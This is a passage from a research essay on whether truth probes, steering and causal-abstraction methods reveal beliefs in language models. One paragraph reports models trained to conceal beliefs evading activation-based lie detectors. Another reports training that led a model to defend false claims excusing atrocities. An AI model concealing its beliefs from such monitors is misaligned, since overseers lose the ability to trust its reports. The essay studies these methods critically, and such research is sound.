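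The proof shows that irrelevant probes can fit, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Two standard clustering methods with no consistency requirement gave similar results. These methods all seem to find whatever feature is most prominent.

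Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies between 50% and 57% when they applied the method to LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe was detecting the word "not", with an average reading above 0.96 for plain sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. The subtraction was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

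### How coherent the readings are

Researchers can also use coherence to test probes trained in some other way. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran such a test on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Their probe, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) introduced in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, divides probability among "true", "false" and "neither".

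Dies and colleagues read a probability for a statement *P*, for another statement *x*, and for the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". In the logic they use, this sentence has the same truth value as *P* unless *x* is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. So "Given *x*, *P*" can't be more likely to be true than *P*. For example, readings of 0.90 for "Oslo is in Norway" and 0.91 for "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" would be incoherent.

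In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs exactly met this condition and three similar ones. But most violations were small. The typical change needed to make a pair coherent was 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

The lack of exact coherence is weak evidence against belief, because people's credences aren't exactly coherent either, and no reasoner with limited computation could make its credences respect every consequence of arithmetic. Approximate coherence is also only weak evidence for belief. The probe for "Given *x*, *P*" was trained on labels that follow the same logic, so two accurate probes would give nearly coherent readings whether or not the model had credences.

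Dies and colleagues use the readings to define the *stability* of a belief *P*. It is the fraction of other statements *x*, excluding those the probe classifies as false, for which the "true" reading for "Given *x*, *P*" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest "true" reading among the statements classified as true. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The reading for *P* alone typically predicted less than half of the variation in stability, so two beliefs can have the same reading but differ in stability.

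To test whether stability mattered for behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar readings and presented the model with three objections from a user. On average, the model's confidence in its first answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 11 of them. Low stability may largely reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the reading, because most of the statements in the role of *x* are about some other city or medicine and have no bearing on *P*.

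### Irrelevant context

A premise placed before a statement can greatly change a probe's reading. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on statements that followed a premise. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". On school science questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one probe's average reading was 0.50 without a premise, 0.92 when relevant premises supported the statement, and 0.10 when they contradicted it.

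The same probe also reacted to premises that should have made no difference. An unrelated premise typically shifted its output 58% as much as a relevant one did, and a string of random characters shifted it 52% as much. Schouten and colleagues had trained this probe on examples with premises. For a similar probe trained on examples without premises, the figures were 90% and 104%, so random characters had about as much effect as a relevant premise. Results for the 13-billion-parameter model were not consistently better.

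When a text presents a false premise as correct, a model could represent either what follows from the premise or what it would otherwise take to be true. Schouten and colleagues found that after OLMo was trained to follow instructions, its later layers relied more on what the text asserted. A probe reading from such a layer may therefore be about the situation in the text rather than the world.

### Characters with false beliefs

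Role-play can change what a speaker would say without changing the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character they wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and another 120 false statements, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected.

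On the probe's scale, ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the reading for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model stood by these claims 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, training the model on a written account of the character's outlook, raised the reading by 0.12, and the model stood by the claims 62% of the time.

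The largest change came from a different kind of training, in which examples of bad advice make a model behave badly in general. This training raised the probe's readings by 0.28 for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities. The model stood by 56% of the false claims in the wider test set. A probe can therefore distinguish two models that both make false claims fluently, which is useful even if the probe does not measure belief.

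Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead, and their results give some reason for concern. After the lighter training, the period's false beliefs had an average probe reading of 0.43, which implies about 0.38 before it. They were therefore already more than a third of the way from false to true without any role-play training. These claims are plausible and appear in many old books, so a probe that measured likelihood would also score them above ordinary falsehoods.

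Some evidence suggests that the probe doesn't simply measure what the character would say. A probe trained to separate claims the character believed from claims it rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe. Within a character, the model was also more likely to defend statements with higher truth-probe readings. The rate rose from about 7% for statements with fairly low readings to 27% for those with fairly high ones, but the correlation was only 0.21.

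Models trained to conceal a belief are a harder test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 such models, whose chains of thought showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors that read activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained to conceal a belief. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

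### Data that would separate the rival readings

Likelihood, common opinion and expected approval all correlate with truth on ordinary facts. The table lists three types of statement on which they diverge, and the reading that a probe for each property should give.

| Statement | Truth | Likelihood | Common opinion | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | Low | High | Low | Low |
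| A truth that the model has learned but most people deny | High | Often low | Low | Depends on the audience |
| An unusual falsehood that only the model's current judge accepts | Low | Low | Low | High |

Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences are of the first type. Researchers could go further by pairing true and false statements to which the model assigns the same probability. In the role-play experiment, such pairs would show whether the probe scores the period's beliefs higher only because they are familiar.

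Testing whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion requires statements that most people get wrong, labeled by experts, and separate evidence that the model has learned the correct answers. Without that evidence, a low reading for a surprising truth might mean only that the model shares the public's mistake. Historical beliefs don't help much, since most educated people now hold the correct view.

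The best data for testing whether a probe measures expected approval would repeat one statement and change only who will judge the answer. For example, a researcher could tell the model that a grader's answer key contains a particular error and see whether the probe's reading for that claim rises. The experiment with Alice comes close, but the prompt described Alice as an expert everyone agreed with, so a probe that followed Alice's opinion might have been responding to expertise, agreement or just the repeated words.

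### Claims that the model could not have settled

None of these experiments tests a truth probe on a set of claims that are definitely true or false but that the model could neither have learned nor worked out. Some of Gekhman and colleagues' obscure questions probably involve such claims, but nobody knows which ones.

The closest cases are the statements that Dies and colleagues label "neither", such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A program invented both names, so there is no hidden fact for the probe to get right or wrong, and the probe's training included the correct label for statements like this. Success on them shows that a probe can detect unfamiliar names. Li and colleagues ran a better test of this kind with invented people, in which only the verbaliser had learned the facts. However, the verbaliser is a language model that describes activations, not a truth probe.

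Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using claims such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" to check whether readings are well calibrated. A sensible credence in this claim is 0.5, but a probe trained by Burns and colleagues' method would tend to read near 0 or 1, because its training penalises anything in between. But nobody knows the answer, so this claim can't show whether a probe is right more often than it should be.

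Factoring claims are better for this purpose because the experimenter knows the answers. A researcher could train a probe only on facts about cities and vocabulary, then apply it unchanged to "The smaller prime factor of *N* ends in 3" for 10,000 new products. The claim would be true for half of them. If the model has no information about the factors, the probe should be right between 49% and 51% of the time in about 19 out of 20 tests.

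A score of 90% would mean much more here than in the invented experiment, where the probe was trained on factoring labels. This probe would not have been trained on such labels, so it could not have learned the size cue from them. Most likely, the network itself would have linked the cue, or the answer, to the direction it uses for ordinary facts. The direction might instead depend on a number's size by coincidence, but that would be unlikely if probes trained on several unrelated subjects all gave the same result.

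Even a score of 50% would be informative. A sensible reasoner with the same limits would give readings close to 0.5 if it knew that half the claims were true, and close to 0.25 otherwise. Confident readings that were wrong half the time would suggest the probe measures something other than the model's credence, or that the model is confident without good reason.

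## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can predict whether a proposition is true from activations that the network never uses again. Many philosophers and AI researchers would not call such activations a belief, because they think a belief has to guide behavior. Use is also one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief, and the only one that researchers can't test just by reading activations.

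*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what a state represents. Information principles concern what the state correlates with. For example, a neuron represents an edge because it fires when an edge is in view. Use principles concern what the state causes. If increasing a unit's activity makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the unit represents cats. Probing relies on information principles alone, and Chalmers reports that philosophers widely doubt that either kind is enough by itself.

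Paul Christiano's working definition of knowledge, from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, is also based on use. Under it, a model knows the value of *X* only if it behaves differently depending on *X* to do better at its training task. Suppose the predictor in the vault predicts different videos depending on whether a thief has a picture to put in front of the camera, and this makes its predictions more accurate. By this definition, the predictor knows about the picture, even if it has no way of telling that it knows.

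The definition isn't precise, as Christiano admits, and the factoring experiment shows one reason. A network that answers "yes" more often for smaller products does better than guessing. Its answers also vary with the last digit of the smaller prime, because that digit is correlated with the product's size in this test. The definition doesn't settle whether the network's behaviour depends on the digit or only on the size.

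### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes several ways of ascribing beliefs to any computation:

- Ask it questions in some encoding and treat its answers as its beliefs, or look for beliefs that would explain the answers.
- Assume that it has a goal and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible. If a program picks a chess move and we assume it wants to win, we might conclude that it expects Black to win a certain line of play.
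- Ask how its behaviour depends on facts about the world, and infer the facts from the behaviour.

An observer can also apply these methods to one part of a computation or to its behaviour under one condition. For example, a system that answers differently in Spanish and English could have two sets of beliefs.

Christiano doesn't try to choose the right method. He thinks different methods would ascribe different beliefs even to the same person, and that there may be no unique answer to what the person "really" believes. He does require the method to be reasonable, which mainly means that the ascription itself must not do the "hard work". This condition rules out the chess-playing waterfall. Christiano gives examples of reasonable methods but no definition, and calls this the biggest source of informality in his proposal.

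One of his own examples is hard to classify. A program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. An observer might ascribe beliefs about Alice to the program by finding her among the atoms. Finding her takes some work, but far less than predicting her behavior without the simulation. If we judge an ascription by how much computation the program saves the observer, this one is reasonable.

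### If a prime had been composite

Christiano illustrates dependence on facts with a program *C* that outputs 1 for the prime number 113,327. If *C* "would have" output 0 had 113,327 been composite, we could say that *C* knows the number is prime. If *C* only probably would have output 0, it knows that the number is probably prime.

But 113,327 could not have been composite. On the usual account, "if *A* had been true, *B* would have been true" means *B* is true in the possible worlds most like ours where *A* is true. There are no possible worlds where 113,327 is composite, so the conditional is trivially true whatever *B* is. Even a program that outputs 1 for every number would pass the test.

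Impossible worlds don't help much. Suppose *C* uses trial division. When it divides 113,327 by 7, it gets 16,189 with a remainder of 4. Now imagine a world where 7 does divide 113,327. If *C*'s circuits work as they do now, it still gets a remainder of 4 and outputs 1. If its arithmetic changes to match, it gets no remainder and outputs 0. Whether *C* knows that the number is prime would then depend on which case we imagined. Christiano himself says it isn't clear that the idea can be made precise.

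The natural fix is to change the number and keep arithmetic the same. We run *C* on other numbers and check that it outputs 0 for the composite ones, which now rules out a program that always outputs 1.

The repaired test is harder to interpret for a program that divides only by the primes below 100. The program correctly outputs 0 for 113,323, which is 7 × 16,189, but wrongly outputs 1 for 113,293, which is 277 × 409. Among numbers of about this size, it outputs 0 for about 96% of composites, so when it outputs 1, we might say that it "probably" would have output 0 if the number were composite. Yet only about 71% of the numbers for which it outputs 1 are prime, because composites are much more common than primes. The 71% is the better estimate of how confident someone should be that a number is prime after seeing a 1.

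A combination lock that opens only for the code 113327 also passes the repaired test. It outputs 1 for that number and 0 for every composite number, but it has nothing to do with primes. We could exclude the lock by requiring *C* to output 1 for other primes too, but that would also exclude a program that had memorised only this prime. Aaronson's account of knowledge, which applies to whole families of questions, has the same problem with isolated facts.

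An experimenter can also change the program's internal state. Suppose *C* stores a bit that records whether it has found a divisor. The experimenter can flip this bit while *C* is working on 113,327 and see whether the output changes to 0. This changes only what the program has recorded about the number, so it doesn't require an impossible world.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three criteria for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. The bit in *C* can meet all three. When the experimenter flips the bit, it misrepresents 113,327 as composite, even though the number could not have been composite.

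### Changing a supposed truth direction

In a language model, the experimenter first has to find something like that bit. The usual candidate is the direction that a truth probe uses. While the model processes a statement, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* at some layer with

*h* + α*d*,

where *d* is the direction and α controls the size of the change. The later layers then compute from the altered activations. If the direction represents truth and the model relies on it, pushing one way should make the model treat false statements as true, and pushing the other way should do the reverse. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a stronger claim than a probe's accuracy can support, and notes that Marks and Tegmark tested their direction both ways.

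Effect sizes vary greatly. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing along truth directions changed the model's yes-or-no label in almost all cases, with Qwen as the main exception. This result is for the combination of layer and strength that changed the most labels, so it is close to the largest effect the experimenters could produce.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a more careful test. The experimenters used 200 questions to find a direction for correct answers in Qwen2-7B and tested it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push one way along this direction to the strongest the other way changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by −0.3, and neither change was statistically significant. The effect was modest, but it depended on the learned direction and not just on disturbing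 the network.

A direction can also be good for prediction but bad for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a general truth direction and directions specific to one domain on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,024 factual questions. Steering with the domain-specific directions improved a measure of truthfulness by 0.05 on average, but the general direction worsened it. A direction based on examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worsened it even more. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be enough for monitoring a model, but not for reliably changing its behaviour.

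Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, include use in their definition of belief. They told models, for example, that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital and let the models reason before answering. To measure how strongly a model represented each city, they copied activations from its reasoning into a separate run, replacing those of a word the model had to describe. A city's *dominance* is the fraction of layers and tokens for which the description mentioned that city.

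For Gemma 3 27B, the median of the correct answer's dominance minus the false answer's was 0.45 when the researchers asked only the question. It fell to −0.22 when they attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when they attributed it to an encyclopedia. Across the experiments, amplifying a chosen answer in the activations made the model give that answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time.

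These representations affect what the models do, but they need not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. Gemma's difference was largest, at −0.49, when the researchers told it to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A model that goes along with a user's false claim may represent "New York" strongly without taking the claim to be true. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this, since they define a belief as what guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true.

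### Why a change in the answer is not enough

Pushing along a direction might change a model's answers because the direction represents saying "yes". *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a "factuality" direction that, in simple contexts, made a model more likely to answer "yes" to every question. The same push could have opposite effects in different contexts. A researcher who tested such a direction only on true-or-false labels in one context could easily mistake it for a truth direction.

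Evidence that a model uses a state is more convincing if changing the state has effects that follow from its supposed content. Chalmers describes an experiment with a network trained to play the board game Othello. The researchers found the activation pattern for a black tile on a certain square and replaced it with the pattern for a white tile. The network's moves then better suited a board with a white tile there. The researchers had not pushed the network towards any particular move, so this is good evidence that it used the pattern to represent the board.

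Chalmers also describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The edit had some of the consequences of a changed belief but not others.

A good test for the factoring experiment would be to change the state that supposedly represents "the smaller prime ends in 3" and ask several questions. If the network then treated the prime as ending in 7, it should also change its answer about the last digit of the other prime, since the product is still the same. A direction that only encoded "say yes" would not produce the right new digit.

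### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Researchers can make this kind of test systematic by comparing a network with an algorithm. Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects and has to output "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm computes one bit for whether the objects in the first pair match and another for the second pair, then outputs "yes" if the bits are equal.

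To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on two inputs, a base and a source. In the base, both pairs match, so the algorithm outputs "yes". In the source, the first pair doesn't match. The researcher copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the first bit from the source run into the base run. The same change to the algorithm's first bit would make it output "no", so the network should output "no" too. The fraction of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If they always agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which is how Geiger and colleagues define carrying out a computation.

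A trained network rarely keeps such a bit in a few separate activations. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as another list of numbers. They swap part of the new list and then convert it back. Geiger and colleagues report that, for the matching task, rotating the activations is enough to find the two-bit algorithm. (In a rotation, each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.)

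If researchers allow every reversible map, the test becomes almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak conditions. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activations lead to each possible output. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that make the network produce the same output. The computation then happens in the map, much as it happens in the interpreter in the waterfall example.

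Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that the problem occurs in practice. In one task, a text mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". They tested an algorithm for this task against language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible alignment map, the agreement was perfect even for models with random parameters. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although neither had learned the task. For the matching task, agreement with a small untrained network was over 80%.

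One reply is that a map should count only if it works on cases unlike those used to train it. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' map failed when they tested it on people's names absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction should help decide which maps to accept. However, the flexible maps in the main experiments did work on new inputs of the same type, and Sutter and colleagues leave the explanation to future research.

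The reply is more convincing for propositions that are hard to compute. To match an untrained network to an algorithm that factors 617-digit products, the map would have to find the factors itself. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but as far as anyone knows, no researcher could train or run one. Flexible maps, like powerful probes, are therefore most misleading for easy tasks.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the task with names, their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's performance during training, which makes them look more trustworthy. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

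Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. A *parasite feature* joins two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output. Their example is a false grammar rule in which a female subject takes a plural verb.

It is easy to build a network that seems to follow this rule. Suppose one activation is −1 when the subject is a man and 1 when it is a woman, and nothing later in the network reads it. Another activation is −0.5 in all the test sentences, because their subjects are singular, and the network outputs a plural verb only if this activation is positive. A researcher takes the sum of the two activations as the supposed feature:

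1. For "the man", the activations are −1 and −0.5, so the sum is −1.5. For "the woman", they are 1 and −0.5, so the sum is 0.5.
2. To transfer the woman's value to the sentence about the man, the researcher has to raise the sum by 2. The map does this by adding 1 to each activation.
3. The second activation is now 0.5, so the network outputs a plural verb.

The reverse swap produces a singular verb, so the network passes the test perfectly, although the subject's gender never affects its verbs in normal operation. A truth probe could mislead in the same way if it combined a direction for familiar statements with one that makes the model answer "true".

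The researchers also found a parasite feature for a rule that a model might plausibly use, carrying the one in addition. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. With a linear map, they could transfer "nothing to carry" from another sum and make the model answer 81. But when they removed from the activations the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So these dimensions could control the answer, but the model hardly needed them. (This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.)

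Removing a state and changing it are therefore complementary tests of whether a model relies on it. If the model does, changing the state should alter the answer in the expected way, and removing it should usually make the model worse at the task. We can also check where the activations for ordinary inputs lie. In a genuine case of number agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that lead to singular and plural verbs. With parasite features, the two groups of inputs were separate, but they did not differ along the direction that controlled the output.

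### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can also study what a model uses without looking inside the network. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a model behaves as if it had a degree of belief. They start from interpretationism, which Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder don't commit to this view, but they test how well such predictions work.

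Nine models were tested on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a simple choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used four probability thresholds, each stated in three ways: as an explicit threshold, as how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, or as a bet.

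For example, suppose a model's credence that a patient has the disease is 0.15. It should accept a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, because the average gain is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points. If the possible gain is only 4 points, it should decline, because it would lose 0.25 points on average. It should also screen the patient if told to screen anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%, but not if told to screen only those above 20%.

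Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case, a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 accounts for everything the 16 answers have in common. If *p*ⱼ is the probability that the model chooses to act in response to prompt *j*, then

log(*p*ⱼ/(1 − *p*ⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ log(*z*/(1 − *z*)).

They estimate αⱼ and βⱼ for each prompt, and require βⱼ to be positive so that a higher *z* always makes action more likely. They also assume that the probabilities the model reports equal *z* on average. These restrictions are essential because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough, which is the same problem as with unrestricted alignment maps.

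After estimating the formula on some of the cases, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The scores generally rose with capability and were much lower for less capable models.

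Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula on two domains and tested it on the third, and they also tried leaving out one way of presenting the decisions. The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate in both tests. Giving each case two hidden numbers made almost no difference. For the best models, the reported probability alone accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance.

Weaker models were less consistent across equivalent prompts. When the prompt described a bet, they often needed a higher probability before acting. Smolin and Wilder think such models can still have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities.

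The models' beliefs also changed as they reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through 30 cases in each domain, five separate times per case, and asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which round came before. Two copies of a model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence. A probe applied before the reasoning starts might read a credence that the model no longer has when it acts.

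All the unknowns in this study were empirical, so it doesn't show whether a single number would work for mathematical claims. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering. If the question were whether the smallest prime factor of 1591 ends in 7, the model might find 37 in response to one prompt and be certain, but give up in response to another and be unsure. A single *z* would then predict its answers badly, even if the answers within each run were consistent.

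Bets could help test a probe. Suppose a probe reads 0.9 for "the smaller prime ends in 3", and the experimenter offers the model a bet that gains 1 point if this is true and loses 4 points if it is false. If the model's credence is 0.9, it should accept, since it would gain 0.5 points on average, but if its credence is 0.5, it should decline, since it would lose 1.5 points on average. If the model consistently declined such bets but bet in line with its reported probabilities on other subjects, the probe's reading would probably not be the model's credence.

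### Behaviour and mechanism

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist couldn't deny this so easily, but interpretationism has difficulty with mathematics. If rationality includes logical omniscience, an interpreter who assumes that a model is rational will predict that it wins any bet about the factors of a 617-digit number. To predict what the model actually does, the interpreter has to assume a more limited kind of rationality, for example by using Soysal's account of what an agent can work out in time.

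Behaviour alone may also be too little evidence of what a model believes. Chalmers contrasts two philosophers who asked in the 1970s how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs from scratch. Donald Davidson let the interpreter use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. For a neural network, those facts include its parameters and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. With these, an interpreter could distinguish a network that tests numbers for primality from one that looks them up in an enormous table, even if the two always gave the same answers.

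Chalmers proposes *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining how AI systems work in terms of their beliefs, goals, credences and other attitudes to propositions. He aims for a *thought logging* system that would list a model's attitudes over time. While a model played chess, the log might show the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win. Chalmers thinks that no broad and reliable method for this exists yet, and that some current methods work better for concepts than for whole propositions.

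A complete log may also be impossible. A system that believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every proposition *q*, so the log would be infinite. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgments that are active at a given time, or the most significant ones. Also, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on whether the system would stop, no algorithm can always determine what they are.

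Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by using broader notions of belief and desire. A thermostat arguably represents the temperature and has a target, even if it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. These broader notions are reasonable for explaining behaviour, but we still have to decide what a state represents. A thermostat that responded to humidity would not represent the temperature just because the two were correlated in its test room.

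### Whether a belief can exist unused

People have many beliefs that they aren't using. Chalmers gives the example of believing, while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. He calls inactive beliefs that can become active *dispositional*, and active ones *occurrent*. He suggests that a neural network's parameters hold its dispositional attitudes and its activations hold its occurrent ones. A belief therefore doesn't have to affect what a system is doing now, as long as the system would use it in suitable circumstances.

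Suppose a network calculates the last digit of the smaller prime at one layer but doesn't use it in its answer. If the prompt asked only whether the product was odd, the network didn't need the digit. The experimenter can return the network to its earlier state and ask a different question, such as whether the prime ends in 3 or whether to accept a bet that it does. If the network then uses the stored digit, it is reasonable to say that it had the belief all along. If it doesn't use the digit for any question, the case for belief is weak.

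On this view, the activation for gender in the invented grammar example cannot be a belief. A probe could read it perfectly, but it isn't connected to anything later in the network, so no prompt could make the network use it.

The case is less clear for the obscure facts that Gekhman and colleagues' probe could pick out but the model never produced. The model might still use the information for another task, such as choosing between two names. If it did, it would have a belief that it could use to recognise the answer but not to recall it.

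A definition based on use may seem too narrow for AI safety. Abram Demski imagines a burglar who steals the diamond without appearing on camera. The system understands what is happening but does nothing, because the theft doesn't affect its reward. The owner would want to know about the theft, even though the information doesn't affect what the system does.

Christiano's definition can cover this case because making predictions counts as behaviour. If information about the theft improves the predictor's predictions of later observations, the predictor knows about the theft even if the system never acts on it. If the information improves no prediction and affects no action, the definition implies that the system doesn't know. A probe that found the information could still help the owner, as a burglar alarm does, without anything having to believe that a theft had occurred.

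## Telling a rule of thumb from a computed answer

Small primes show how to tell a network that relies on a cheap cue from one that has computed the answer. The rule "prime unless divisible by 2, 3 or 5" gives the right answer for 93 of the 100 whole numbers from 101 to 200. (Always answering "not prime" would be right 79 times.)

The rule classifies 28 of these numbers as prime, but only 21 are. The other seven are 119, 121, 133, 143, 161, 169 and 187, whose smallest prime factors are 7, 11 or 13. The rule cannot separate primes from composites among these 28 numbers. Its high score comes from the other 72, which have an obvious small factor.

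A better test uses matched cases, which the rule treats alike but which have different right answers. For example, 143 and 149 both pass the rule, but 143 is 11 × 13 and 149 is prime. A network that only applied the rule would treat them the same. The 21 primes and seven composites form 147 such pairs. The table shows how the rule performs with more divisors.

| Divisors tried | Right answers out of 100 | Matched pairs told apart out of 147 |
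|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 93 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96 | 63 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 99 | 126 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 100 | 147 |

The test in the last row is exact for numbers up to 200, since every composite number in that range has a prime factor of 13 or less. Its overall accuracy is close to the crude rule's, but the matched pairs distinguish the two completely. But the six divisions first give a wrong answer at 289, which is 17 × 17.

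An experimenter can test any suspected cue the same way. In the factoring test, they could pair each product whose smaller prime ends in 3 with a product of almost the same size whose smaller prime ends in another digit. The accuracy of a probe that relied on size would fall from 90% to about 50%.

Matching removes only the cues that the experimenter has thought of. A network that also divided by 7 would tell 63 of the pairs apart, and an experimenter who had matched only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 might conclude that it had tested for primality. Its errors would show otherwise, because it would classify 119 and 133 as composite but not 121 or 143. Products of two large primes need no matching if the experimenter draws the primes without introducing a flaw, since nobody knows of any other cue that is easy to compute.

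A network that fails on matched cases may still have an opinion about them. Of the 28 numbers that pass the rule, 75% are prime, so for an agent limited to those three divisions, 0.75 is a calibrated credence that any one of them is prime. If a probe reads 0.75 for both 143 and 149, the network has probably not worked out which is prime, but it may have a reasonable credence about each.

### What fits in one forward pass

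Complexity theory can sometimes show in advance that a type of network can't do better than a rule of thumb on a whole family of questions. The main results compare transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, with circuits of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that these circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed however long the input is, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate computes "and", "or" or "not", or checks whether at least half of its inputs are 1.

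William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that every yes-or-no problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed and that the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

TC⁰ circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer dividing 1591 by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 37 all at once. Problems where each step depends on the one before are harder for these circuits. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and rearranges the cups many times. A person can follow the ball one rearrangement at a time, but if a standard conjecture is true, no TC⁰ circuit can track it through arbitrarily many rearrangements, and so no transformer can in a single pass.

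A chain of thought removes this limit, because the model can write down where the ball is after each move. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve problems like the cups if the number of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the input's length. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. So if factoring has no polynomial-time method, a transformer can't factor every number with a chain of thought of polynomial length.

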